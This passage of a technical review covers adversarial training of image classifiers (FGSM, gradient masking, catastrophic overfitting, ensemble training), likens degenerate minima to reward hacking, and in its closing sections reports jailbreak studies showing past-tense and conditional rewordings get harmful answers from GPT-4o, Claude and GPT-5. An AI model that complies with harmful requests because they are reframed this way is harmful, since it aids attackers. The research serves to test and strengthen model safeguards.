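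A result in the paper's appendix complicates the transfer test. The random-step attack on the trained Inception v3 caused 64.8% error on that network, but its noise caused only 23.2% error on Inception v4, less than the plain one-step noise did. So an attack that is strong on its source network can transfer poorly. Transfer rates depend partly on how far two networks share the same weak points, and adversarial training may have moved Inception v3's. The transfer test is therefore more convincing when combined with the random-step test, which found many harmful changes that the gradient at the photograph had missed. The network could still have learned to recognize some of the attack's noise as well as to weaken the attack.

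The same pattern appeared on handwritten digits when Tramèr and colleagues trained several small networks on FGSM examples. They computed the attack from each network's predicted label so that the correct label could not leak. The last three columns of the table are error rates after adversarial training.

| Network | Approximation ratio, ordinary | Approximation ratio, trained | FGSM | FGSM, best transferred | Random step, then FGSM |
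|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 0% | 2.2% | 10.7% | 14.8% |
| B, with input dropout | 25% | 8% | 11.6% | 8.9% | 11.1% |
| B, without input dropout | 23% | 1% | 4.3% | 17.9% | 40.6% |
| C | 25% | 0% | 3.7% | 29.3% | 17.1% |
| D | 49% | 16% | 25.5% | 32.1% | 47.5% |

Network D has no convolutional layers, and after training it was close to linear. Its approximation ratio stayed the highest, as the theory predicts for a network whose loss surface curves less. It also has the worst FGSM score in the table because the attack still worked on it.

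Input dropout means ignoring a random selection of pixels during training. Network B, which was trained with it, was the only network on which neither a transferred attack nor a random step beat plain FGSM. Tramèr and colleagues think the random selection made the training noise more varied. The benefit did not carry over well to the other designs, and they did not use input dropout in their ImageNet training because earlier work had found that it hurts accuracy there.

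An attack that exposes the problem isn't necessarily strong enough to train on. After training on the random-step attack, network A correctly classified more than 90% of digits perturbed by that attack, but only 18.0% of digits perturbed by PGD with 20 steps.

### How training gets there

To say that a network "learns" to weaken an attack suggests foresight, as if training worked out how the attack would respond to each change in the parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues had already explained, when they introduced FGSM, why gradient descent can't do this. By the chain rule, a change in the parameters affects the training loss in two ways:

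$$\frac{d}{d\theta}L\big(\theta,\,x+\hat\delta(\theta),\,y\big)=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial\hat\delta}\,\frac{\partial\hat\delta}{\partial\theta}$$

The first term is the direct effect on how the network classifies the attacked image, and the second is the indirect effect through the attack. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, and the sign stays the same under a tiny change in the parameters, except where it flips and has no derivative. The second term therefore drops out, and each update treats the noise as fixed.

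The attack must weaken as a side effect of training. An update that lowers the loss on the current noise may also change the direction of the loss gradient near the image. The next attack then moves in the wrong direction and finds a low loss, which leaves little training signal to correct the gradient.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) measures how weak that corrective pressure is in CIFAR10 networks trained with FGSM. Within 100 batches, the cosine similarity between the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00, and accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 44% to 11%. Pan then moved in a straight line from a running average of the parameters, which was still robust, to the current parameters, recomputing the training attack along the way. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% and was no lower at the current parameters than at the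 average, while robust accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value.

On this evidence, training mostly failed to penalise the weakening rather than rewarding it, a milder process than in the one-pixel illustration, where the loss drops sharply. Pan suggests that the parameters drift because nothing constrains them. But the theory is informal and the runs are few. Pan also finds that the drift under plain FGSM has a persistent direction, which random wandering alone can't explain.

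A single-step attack can also fail by stepping too far in a good direction. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, trained a network at ε = 8 until its robustness collapsed, then tested it with FGSM changes of other sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at a size of 2 but stayed high at 6. The harmful region lay between the image and the point the training attack reached, so the full step jumped over it. They attribute this to the fixed step size, because training lowers the loss only in the narrow region where the attack always lands.

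Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, also blame the attack's fixed size, because the distance from each image to the nearest decision boundary changes as a network learns. They conclude that degenerate minima would arise even if the attacked images were generated using other networks.

Fixed sizes can't be the full explanation, though, because Kurakin and colleagues drew a different ε for each training image and their network still had misleading gradients. Galloway and colleagues' argument also comes from an analysis of linear classifiers, for which FGSM is exact and the degenerate minimum, as Tramèr and colleagues define it, cannot occur. Varying the step size should help against overshooting, but it doesn't correct an attack that steps in the wrong direction.

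### The comparison with reward hacking

Tramèr and colleagues liken the degenerate minimum to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer didn't intend. They take the idea from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Its standard example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess, and so can earn the reward by closing its eyes instead of cleaning the room.

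The comparison works well in one respect. The robot's actions affect both the room and the camera that measures how clean it is, just as a network's parameters affect both its classifications and the attack that measures how robust they are. Either measurement can therefore be improved by making the camera or the attack less effective.

The robot analogy works less well if the robot closes its eyes because it expects a reward. FGSM training involves no such expectation, as the missing term in the chain rule shows. However, reward hacking doesn't strictly require one. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects examples of reward hacking, notes that it can occur in any system that maximises an objective, not just in reinforcement learning.

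One remedy Amodei and colleagues suggest is to train the reward function in advance and then freeze it, so that the agent can't influence it. They warn that a frozen reward function can't improve later, which may create other weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble adversarial training applies much the same idea to attacks by taking some of them from other, frozen networks.

### Gradient masking and how to detect it

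Misleading gradients are a form of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the harmful inputs. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) applies the term to gradients that are too small or too noisy, or that point the wrong way, whether or not the developer intended this.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish masking that a network learns in training, as in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, from masking caused by a defence's design. The design might, for example, include a processing step with no usable derivative or alter each image at random. The researchers examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, whose developers all claimed that they resisted attackers with full access to the network. Seven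 of the defences relied on masking caused by their design. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly.

PGD adversarial training was one of the two that did not. Uesato and colleagues tested it separately with SPSA, an attack that never computes a gradient. SPSA makes small random changes to the whole image and estimates a direction from how the output responds, so masked gradients don't mislead it in the same way. A PGD-trained CIFAR10 network kept 47% accuracy under a gradient attack and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where the gradient attack failed on only 0.2% of images. SPSA cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images before classifying them, from 75% to 10%.

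Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, argue that PGD training also reaches a degenerate minimum. They trained a digit classifier against changes with a limit on each pixel, then attacked it with changes limited in overall size instead. Under this new limit, the classifier had 92.8% accuracy against PGD but 0.0% against their own attack, which uses information about curvature. Under the limit used in training, however, their attack only lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 91.3%. The large failure therefore lay outside the threat the network had trained on, and they saw nothing similar on CIFAR10.

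Whether gradient masking works depends on the attack. The trained Inception v3 masks its gradients well enough to defeat a single-step attack but not an iterative one. Other networks can also defeat attacks that take a few steps. Pan found that a collapsed network's accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while its accuracy under ten-step PGD plunged. A developer who replaces FGSM with a slightly better attack may therefore get a result that is just as falsely reassuring.

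Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack is failing because of masking:

- a single-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one;
- random sampling finds harmful inputs where the gradient attack finds none;
- the attack doesn't reach 100% success even when it may change the image without limit;
- allowing larger changes doesn't increase its success.

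A competent attacker should never produce any of these signs, because someone with full access can also run the black-box attack, and someone allowed to make large changes can also make small ones. Athalye and colleagues caution that a defence could show none of the signs and still be masking its gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) applies the second sign by comparing SPSA with FGSM, PGD and another gradient attack. On a network with useful gradients, all three should beat SPSA.

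Transferred attacks still reveal weaknesses in new defences. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier that combines predictions from several layers and from noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. It kept about 62% accuracy on CIFAR10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and 54% when they ran PGD on it directly for 500 steps. They then made a simplified copy of the defence, replacing its unusual rule for combining predictions with a plain average, and used adversarial images made against the copy to attack the real defence. Accuracy fell to 33%, and further refinements, such as averaging gradients over the defence's random noise, lowered it to 11%.

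A bug can also make an attack look stronger than it is. The defence's developer found one in an earlier version of the same evaluation, where it allowed changes ten times larger than the defence's limit. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images to disk and checking them against the original defence with a separate program.

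## When a weak attack is enough for training, and how training collapses

FGSM training can end in a degenerate minimum, but Wong and colleagues used it to train robust classifiers with a single gradient step per image. Researchers had long dismissed this method as ineffective. Its success depended on small details of the attack.

### One step from a random point

The idea came from free adversarial training, an earlier shortcut that also takes full-size FGSM steps but produces networks that withstand PGD. Free training starts each step from the change left over from the previous one, while plain FGSM starts from the unaltered image. A change computed for one batch of images should do little for the next, so Wong and colleagues guessed that almost any non-zero start would help.

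Their attack is PGD with a single step of size α, starting from a perturbation drawn uniformly between −ε and ε for each pixel value. They trained CIFAR10 networks at ε = 8 brightness levels and tested them against a strong version of PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

| Training attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the unaltered image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
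| One step of 8 from the previous batch's change | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| One step of 8 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

On the same fast training schedule, FGSM training with a random start gave most of the robustness of PGD training in less than a fifth of the time, but PGD training was 4.6 percentage points better. Wong and colleagues describe the random start as making FGSM training as effective as PGD training, which is true if the comparison is with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for their PGD-trained network. That network had a different design and was tested with a weaker attack.

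These networks could have learned to mask their gradients from PGD too, so Wong and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits (the MNIST collection) and verified them exactly. They turned the search for a harmful change into a mixed-integer linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that a solver can settle with certainty. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1 of the range from white to black, the FGSM-trained network was provably robust on 96.8% of digits and the PGD-trained one on 96.7%. Attacking the networks with PGD had given figures of 97.5% and 97.7%, so PGD missed harmful changes on at most about 1% of digits.

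The proof covers an easy case, though. Exact verification would have taken too long at ε = 0.3, the value used to train both networks, and for any network that handles larger images. Digits are also unusually simple to defend. Tramèr and colleagues kept the error rate under an iterative attack to 11.4% or less without any adversarial training, just by rounding every pixel to black or white before classifying the image.

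### Why random starts had failed before

Tramèr and colleagues trained a digit classifier on their own random-step attack, but it still failed against PGD. In their attack, the random move and the gradient step each shift every pixel value by half of ε, so the total change is always −ε, 0 or ε.

Wong and colleagues tested the effects of the start and the step size separately on MNIST, with ten training runs for each combination. The last column gives the mean robust accuracy and its standard deviation over the runs.

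| Random start | Gradient step | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly half of ε, up or down | Half of ε | 34.6% ± 36.1 |
| Exactly half of ε, up or down | ε | 26.5% ± 32.5 |
| Anywhere from −ε to ε | Half of ε | 72.9% ± 10.4 |
| Anywhere from −ε to ε | ε | 86.2% ± 0.8 |

The uniform start made most of the difference. The very large spread in the first row means Tramèr and colleagues' method sometimes produced a fairly robust network and sometimes a useless one, so their single result depended partly on luck.

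Wong and colleagues concluded that training examples need to cover the full range of changes an attacker can make. They argued that a network that sees only three possible changes to a pixel value becomes robust only to those three. As evidence, they ran PGD on a CIFAR10 network whose training had failed and found that the harmful changes to pixel values were mostly between zero and the limit, whereas on a robust network they were mostly near the limit.

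### Catastrophic overfitting

The failures in the first table happened suddenly. During single-step training, a reasonably robust network loses its robustness to PGD within an epoch or two, while its accuracy on the training attack goes up. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) follows one such run on CIFAR10 at ε = 8. For more than 20 epochs, FGSM was a good substitute for PGD, since the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM. Then, around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% at the same time, so a developer who tracked only FGSM accuracy would have thought the model had become much more robust.

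Pan saved networks every 25 batches to look at the collapse more closely. Most of the robustness disappeared within 75 batches, and an epoch in those experiments has about 380. Accuracy on unaltered images rose at the same time, so it could not serve as a warning either. Of the images the network had classified robustly, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image. These tended to be images it had only narrowly classified correctly even without an attack.

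An experiment by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, supports the same conclusion. They sorted the images in each batch into four groups by the network's confidence in its predictions, and raised ε from 8 to 16 for one group at a time. Training stayed stable when the high-confidence images got the larger changes, but was prone to collapse when the low-confidence ones did. Zhao and colleagues think the network relies on artefacts of the attack to handle images it can't yet classify. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) similarly likens the collapse to a backdoor, which would be consistent with He and colleagues' finding that collapsed networks predicted whatever label the attack had used.

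The collapse is easy to detect because accuracy drops suddenly. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images and stopped training if accuracy had dropped sharply. Stopping early raised final PGD accuracy from zero to 38.9% for the network trained from the unaltered image, and to 40.4% for the one trained with a step of 16. Both networks classified only about 71% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84% for the best random-start network, because their training had been cut short.

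The check must also be strong enough to detect the collapse. Three-step PGD missed it in Pan's experiments, perhaps because three steps of 2 brightness levels can move a pixel value at most 6 from its start, while the threat model allows 8.

### Shorter changes matter more than random ones

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start lets FGSM training work at larger perturbation sizes but doesn't prevent the collapse. On CIFAR10, plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6 and random-start training up to ε = 9. At ε = 10, random-start training also ended with 0% accuracy under PGD. Early stopping recovered some robustness at larger sizes, but at ε = 16 the network reached only 22.2% accuracy, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training.

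They also tested whether training examples need to cover the full range of allowed perturbations. They trained a network on ten-step PGD but pushed every entry of each perturbation to −ε or ε. It reached 50.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. Training examples therefore don't need to cover the full range if the attack takes enough steps.

Their own explanation is that the random start makes the change smaller. Some entries start on the far side of zero, and the gradient step doesn't carry them all the way to the limit. For a step α between 0 and 2ε, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is

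$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

Applying this formula to Wong and colleagues' settings at ε = 8 reproduces their pattern of successes and failures:

| Start | Step α | Root-mean-square change | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 8 | 8.0 | 0.00% |
| Random | 8 | 6.5 | 44.01% |
| Random | 10 | 7.1 | 46.06% |
| Random | 16 | 8.0 | 0.00% |

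A step of 16 is long enough to cross the entire permitted range, so every entry of the perturbation ends up at one end of that range, and the random start no longer makes the perturbation smaller.

Shorter changes help because FGSM treats the loss as a straight line. To a first approximation, the resulting error grows with the square of the distance from the point where the attack computes the gradient. If this is the reason random starts work, taking a shorter step from the unaltered image should work too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks with a step of 7 and no randomness. These networks had 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% for random-start training and 36.4% for plain FGSM with a step of 8. All three used early stopping.

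But length can't explain the failures on MNIST. In Tramèr and colleagues' attack, the random move and the gradient step cancel for roughly half of the pixel values, so the root-mean-square change is only about 0.7ε. Relative to ε, that is shorter than any change in the table, and training on it was still unreliable. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested variety on CIFAR10 with a ten-step attack, so variety may still matter for single-step training on digits.

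### When one gradient is enough

FGSM assumes that the loss is linear near each image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close to linear it is using gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within ε of it.

In their CIFAR10 run, alignment was 0.85 before training began and fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. They also proved that alignment starts at 0.5 or above in a randomly initialised network with one sufficiently large convolutional layer. Single-step training therefore begins with an attack that works, but the attack can stop working later.

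A small change in the network can cause this collapse. A network with just four filters, small pattern detectors that slide across the image, collapsed in the same way. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as the gradients come apart:

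$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here η is a random change within the permitted range, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty directly trains the network to stay in the region where FGSM works. With it, FGSM training did not collapse at any perturbation size tested, even ε = 32, or when training ran for 200 epochs. But minimising the penalty requires the gradient of a gradient, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM and cancelled much of the time saved by using a single-step attack.

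Free adversarial training and two-step PGD use somewhat stronger attacks than FGSM, but they also collapsed, at larger values of ε. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at ε = 2 or ε = 4. Kurakin and colleagues' network, which failed against small-step attacks, had been trained with ε of up to 16. How weak a training attack can be and still work therefore depends on ε.

### Single-step training in 2026

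There are now more than 20 fast training methods meant to avoid the collapse. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares them all using the same network designs, training schedule and data, and tests them with AutoAttack. The table gives robust accuracy at ε = 8 for a selection of them. CIFAR-100 has photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

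| Training method | CIFAR10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes on CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 |

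NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs for unaltered and attacked images. LIET removes information about the label from training to counter something like label leaking. It comes within half a percentage point of multi-step training on all three datasets in less than half the time. GradAlign is much less attractive on larger images, since it took about ten hours on Tiny-ImageNet, two hours longer than multi-step PGD.

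Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. They surpass it by a clear margin only when PGD training doesn't use weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the parameters. Weight averaging raised PGD training's CIFAR10 score from 44.3% to 50.5%, and the best single-step methods roughly match that higher score.

Reliability is a bigger problem than average performance. On CIFAR10, the standard deviation for random-start FGSM was 5.3 points over three runs, and for ELLE, a method that encourages a locally linear loss, it was 25.3 points around a mean of 32.5%. NuAT is the best single-step method on CIFAR10 but does worse than plain FGSM on both harder datasets. Teymourian and colleagues found a similar pattern with N-FGSM, which draws its random start from a range wider than ε. It scores 47.8% on CIFAR10 in Pan and Yao's benchmark,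 but had 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset.

Teymourian and colleagues' method, SORA, reached 35.5% on PathMNIST by shortening the attack's step whenever the loss surface becomes more curved. They estimate the curvature by comparing the gradient used for the attack with the gradient at the attacked image, nearly all of which training computes anyway. A fall in the similarity between these gradients also gives early warning of collapse. In one run, the similarity began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly separated.

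Pan's method lets the collapse begin and then undoes it. After every epoch, it measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below the best so far, the method replaces the network's parameters with their running average, which is usually still robust. Four CIFAR10 runs averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, matching multi-step training in about half the time. The timing of the reset is critical. In one run, raising the threshold from 8 points to 10 delayed the reset by an epoch, and final accuracy was 7.9% instead of 50.6%.

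There is still little evidence that the reset prevents collapse. Two of four runs collapsed without it and none of four collapsed with it, but it was triggered in only one of those four, so the other avoided collapse must be due to chance. Pan acknowledges that no collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also can't prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because there the running average loses its robustness too.

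### Checking with a stronger attack

Single-step training works while the attack remains a fair approximation of the worst case. Because the training loss doesn't show when this stops being true, even the successful methods depend on a stronger attack at some stage. Pan and Yao's benchmark uses the version of each network that did best against ten-step PGD on validation images, which is a form of early stopping. Without that selection, plain FGSM would presumably have scored near zero on CIFAR10, as it did for Wong and colleagues, instead of 37.3%. This check takes little compute for images, but there may be no equivalent for text.

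PGD can be too weak to measure robustness reliably. Zhao and colleagues' single-step method has 59.3% accuracy on CIFAR10 under 50-step PGD, four points above the better of two methods trained on ten-step attacks. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy is 48.1%, more than a point below that method. They present the PGD result as evidence of greater robustness, but the 11-point drop suggests that much of the advantage is specific to PGD. Similarly, on CIFAR10, LIET does better than multi-step training with weight averaging under PGD but worse under AutoAttack.

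The PGD check would have missed one of Pan's collapsed networks. Its accuracy on validation images under ten-step PGD was still 59% at the end of training, so the check would never have triggered a reset. On test images, its accuracy was 26% under 50-step PGD and 8% under AutoAttack. Pan attributes the gap to the network having memorised the validation distribution, which is puzzling because training never used those images. Some of the gap may come from using 50 attack steps instead of 10.

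## Fixed sets of attacks that the model cannot influence

FGSM training can reach a degenerate minimum because the network's parameters also determine the attack. Developers can remove this dependence by computing or collecting a fixed set of attacks before training. However, any such set covers only a tiny part of what an attacker may do.

Let A be the set of changes in the training data and S, as before, the set of all changes that the threat allows. For any parameters θ,

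$$\max_{\delta\in A} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

Unlike in FGSM training, a low value on the left-hand side means that the model handles every attack in A. The right-hand side stays high if the model fails on attacks outside A. Robustness may spread from A to the rest of S, but the training loss does not measure how far.

A model can have this problem without any shortcut or masked gradients. Tramèr and colleagues tested the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD. They rotated the test digits by 20 degrees and then attacked them with small pixel changes. Accuracy fell to 65%, whereas rotation alone left it above 95%. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the threat includes rotation, which the training attack never used.

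### Attacks from frozen networks

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy for the degenerate minimum. The developer generates some of the attacked images using other networks, which are trained in advance and never updated. Noise that fools one network often fools another, so noise from a frozen network can roughly substitute for the worst permitted change.

They replaced half of the photographs in each batch with attacked versions, using the one-step attack that aims at the least likely label. For each batch, they computed the noise on a randomly chosen network, either a frozen one or the one in training. Attacks computed on the network in training therefore made up a third or a quarter of the total. Developers can compute the frozen networks' gradients once for the whole training set, so each batch takes less computation on average than in ordinary adversarial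 training. But training took more epochs, 280 instead of 187 for Inception v3.

For the test, they ran five kinds of attack on three networks that were not used in training, and on those three combined. The last column of the table gives the error rate under the most damaging of these 20 transferred attacks, at ε = 16.

| Network | Source of training attacks | No attack | Direct one-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
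|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Itself and two frozen networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Itself and three frozen networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | None | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself and two frozen networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

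Both networks get about a fifth of unaltered photographs wrong, so total error rates understate the improvement. The worst transferred attack added 18.8 percentage points of error to the Inception v3 trained only on its own attacks, and 10.4 points to the one also trained on attacks from two frozen networks. For Inception ResNet v2, the added error fell from 14.7 points to 6.8.

Adding a third frozen network hardly helped against transferred attacks. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from making the attacks independent of the network being trained, and little from the variety of attacks. But they used the same one-step attack on every frozen network, so a third one can't have added much variety.

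The remedy reduced gradient masking. On Inception v3, the one-step attack reached 13% or 18% of the strong attack's loss, depending on the number of frozen networks, compared with 7% after ordinary adversarial training and 19% with no adversarial training. Two gradient steps again did more damage than a random step followed by one gradient step. However, direct iterative attacks and the direct random-step attack succeeded about as often as before, because an attacker with the network's parameters had better gradients and could still find harmful changes.

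A 2017 competition showed that a defence can have high average accuracy over a list of attacks and still do badly against some of them. Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 defences in the opening round, with 95.3% accuracy on an easy subset of ImageNet. The defence that won the final round also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against some of the submitted attacks. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy kept at least 53.6% against every attack. It randomly altered each image before passing it to Tramèr and colleagues' network, which they had published after the first round.

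### A guarantee for similar attackers

Tramèr and colleagues also give a theorem. Informally, if a network withstands the frozen attackers it trained on, its error is bounded against any future attacker who is not much stronger than they are on average. The formal version comes from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from one source of data and then face another. With probability at least 1 − p,

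$$R_{\text{future}}(h)\;\le\;\hat R_{\text{train}}(h)\;+\;D\;+\;2C_N\;+\;O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)}{N}}\right)$$

Here h is the trained network, R_future is its expected loss under the future attacker, and R̂_train is its average loss on N attacked training images. C_N measures how flexible the family of possible networks is. Both C_N and the last term shrink as N grows.

Most of the difficulty is in D, the distance between the old attackers and the new one. It is based on how often two networks from the family give the same answer, first on one old attacker's images and then on the new attacker's. D is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of networks, averaged over the old attackers. It tends to be small if the old and new attacks rank networks in the same order of robustness. "Not much stronger" is therefore closer to "not very different", so a weak attack of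 an unfamiliar kind can fall outside the guarantee.

Nobody can compute D for an attacker who has not appeared yet. D is also large for deep networks. If two networks in the family can agree on nearly all the familiar attacked images and disagree on nearly all the new ones, D is close to 1 and the bound is useless. D should be large for an attacker who optimises noise directly against the finished network, given how well such attacks worked in the experiments. Tramèr and colleagues say that they would prefer a guarantee against arbitrary attackers, but that such a guarantee seems unachievable for a task of ImageNet's size.

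### Refusals and the past tense

Refusal training often uses a fixed set too. Developers can't include every way of phrasing a harmful request, so they depend on the model to generalise, and it often does. For example, models that learn to refuse in English tend to refuse in other languages as well.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found a much simpler change that refusal training had not covered. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn each of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test collection, into a question about how people did it in the past. An attack counted as successful if any of 20 rewordings produced a harmful answer.

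On OpenAI's GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% with GPT-4 as the judge, or to 65% and 73% with two other judges. Some of the rise comes from the number of tries, but a single rewording succeeded 57% of the time. The rate rose from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which had a system prompt urging it to be safe. Future-tense questions worked less well, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude.

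OpenAI's early reasoning models did little better, at 84% for o1-mini and 78% for o1-preview. But many of their answers were too vague to be much use to an attacker, and the Llama 3 judge counted only 50% for each.

The same experiments show that a model's resistance to one attack can be a poor guide to its resistance to another. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried GCG suffixes that other researchers had optimised on Vicuna, an open model. According to the Llama 3 judge, the suffixes succeeded on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% against the newer GPT-4o. Past-tense questions succeeded on 47% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% against GPT-4o. Andriushchenko and Flammarion take this as a sign that developers patch known attacks, though the suffixes may simply transfer badly to a model less like Vicuna. R2D2, an open model trained specifically against GCG, gave harmful answers to 98%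 of the requests in the past tense, compared with 23% when asked directly.

They then tried to close the gap by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. The training data contained 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a stock refusal, plus varying amounts of ordinary conversation. They tested the model on the other 50 requests and measured how often it wrongly refused 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

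| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense success rate | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to stop the attack on requests the model had not seen in training. But the test used the same rewording as the training data, so we can't tell whether the model also became safer against other rewordings. The steep rise in wrong refusals suggests that part of the gain came from refusing more requests on sensitive topics, whether harmful or not. The harmless test requests were apparently written as instructions, whereas a history student's questions would resemble the new training examples much more closely, so the fine-tuned model might refuse those even more often.

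### Newer models

The gap was still there in late 2025. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, wrote 60 harmful requests based on crime and fraud in West Africa and put each to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in English and Hausa. Across models and languages, 60.0% of present-tense requests got an unsafe answer, compared with 84.4% in the past tense and 42.8% in the future tense. Tense had the largest effect on GPT-5.1 in English, where unsafe answers rose from 38.3% in the present to 83.3% in the past.

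A 60% success rate for plain requests is suspiciously high for models of that generation. Some of the requests were mild, such as how to cheat in a supervised exam, and another language model did most of the judging, so the rates are a poor measure of how often these models give seriously dangerous help. The difference between tenses is more informative because every version of a request went through the same judge, though a judge might still treat a general account of past crimes as unsafe.

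*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared older jailbreaks, including past-tense rewording, on 11 models. With one try per request, past-tense rewording succeeded 45% of the time on GPT-5, 61% on OpenAI's o3 and 73% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its success rate on GPT-4o was 61%, close to the 57% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured two years earlier with different requests. Four other old templates, including ciphers and a supposed developer mode, succeeded on only 1% to 5% of requests to GPT-5.

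Xu and colleagues also used a second copy of each model as a filter, instructed to rate how likely a request was to have a harmful purpose. GPT-5's copy let through 73% of the past-tense questions, and one of its outputs cited academic interest as the reason. Their judge has a lenient standard for success, since any information that someone could plausibly misuse is enough.

That leniency matters for the comparison between o3 and GPT-5. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), o3 had refusal training, while GPT-5 Thinking had safe-completion training, which focuses on whether the answer is safe. Such training should depend less on how the user words the request, and GPT-5's rate is indeed lower. But the two models differ in many other ways, and a lenient judge may still count a safe answer to a history question as a successful attack.

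None of these tests includes a model from 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since.

### The form of a request

Rewording a request in the past tense changes both its tense and its form, from a command to a question. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, separated these two changes by writing the JailbreakBench requests in eight grammatical forms and putting them to 16 open models, ten times each. Conditional requests, which ask what would happen if someone wanted to do the thing, succeeded most often on every model, with success rates 15 to 71 percentage points higher than those of commands.

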